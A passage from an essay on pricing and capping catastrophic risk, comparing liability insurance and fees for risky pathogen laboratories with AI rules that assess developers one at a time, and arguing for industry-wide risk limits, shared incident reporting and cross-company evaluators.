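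Under the proposal, a central body could assess the risk and set the price, or governments could require laboratories to buy liability insurance and let insurers set it. Insurers would have a motive to find unusually risky laboratories, which inspectors may miss, and could demand extra containment before insuring them.

Both versions depend on an estimate of p, and the estimates differ. With the same $10 trillion in damage, Fouchier's figure for his laboratory gives a price of $300 a year, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's range gives $1 billion to $10 billion. Insurers would need expensive models for what may be a very small market, although a government could pay for them.

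Insurance has a further weakness when the damage is very large. No insurer could pay $10 trillion. If an insurer's liability were capped at $10 billion, a premium based on expected claims would reflect only a thousandth of that harm. It would also be hard to prove which laboratory was responsible, as it was after the foot-and-mouth leak of 2007, and after an extinction nobody would be left to make a claim. A fee that laboratories pay in advance, based on a central assessment, avoids these problems.

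A price also doesn't cap the total. If many funders decide that the research is worth the money, the number of laboratories can keep growing, and so can E. A limit on the total holds the risk down but may exclude valuable work. Governments could combine the two by fixing the total and auctioning shares of it.

### One developer at a time, or the whole industry

AI rules mostly judge each developer separately. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks of their own models, and to report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with developers one by one. This approach suits accidents that happen separately at each company, because it lowers p, each company's own risk.

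A standard for each company's risk doesn't limit the number of companies. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can train models above that threshold, and the total risk can rise even if every company meets the same standard. If governments accepted a total yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of an irreversible loss of control, five developers could each take a risk of 1 in 50,000, but fifty could each take only 1 in 500,000. A rule that kept the total risk at that level would have to become ten times stricter as the field grew from five developers to fifty.

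Separate reviews can also miss a danger that the developers share. If five companies rely on the same training methods and the same safety argument, a regulator could approve all five without noticing that it had accepted one argument five times. Someone has to examine the shared argument once, for everyone, and treat the chance that it is wrong as a risk of the whole industry.

The proposals for coordination in 2026 come closer to this. Amodei addressed his call for a slower pace to all the leading developers. A company can't safely slow down alone, because it could hand the lead to a less careful rival, but a joint slowdown could give researchers more time without that risk. If developers also shared their incident reports, one company's near miss could lead to repairs at all of them. Outside evaluators of the kind that Anthropic has promised to admit would help most if they could compare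 notes across companies, because an evaluator confined to one developer can judge only that developer's p.

Coordination has its own risks. If every company adopts the same safeguard, a flaw in it could cause failures at all of them. An agreement among today's leading companies would also leave out later entrants, including groups that run open-weight models. A slower pace does not in itself limit risk. To know whether it was slow enough, governments or developers would first have to agree on an acceptable total risk and on who should track it.
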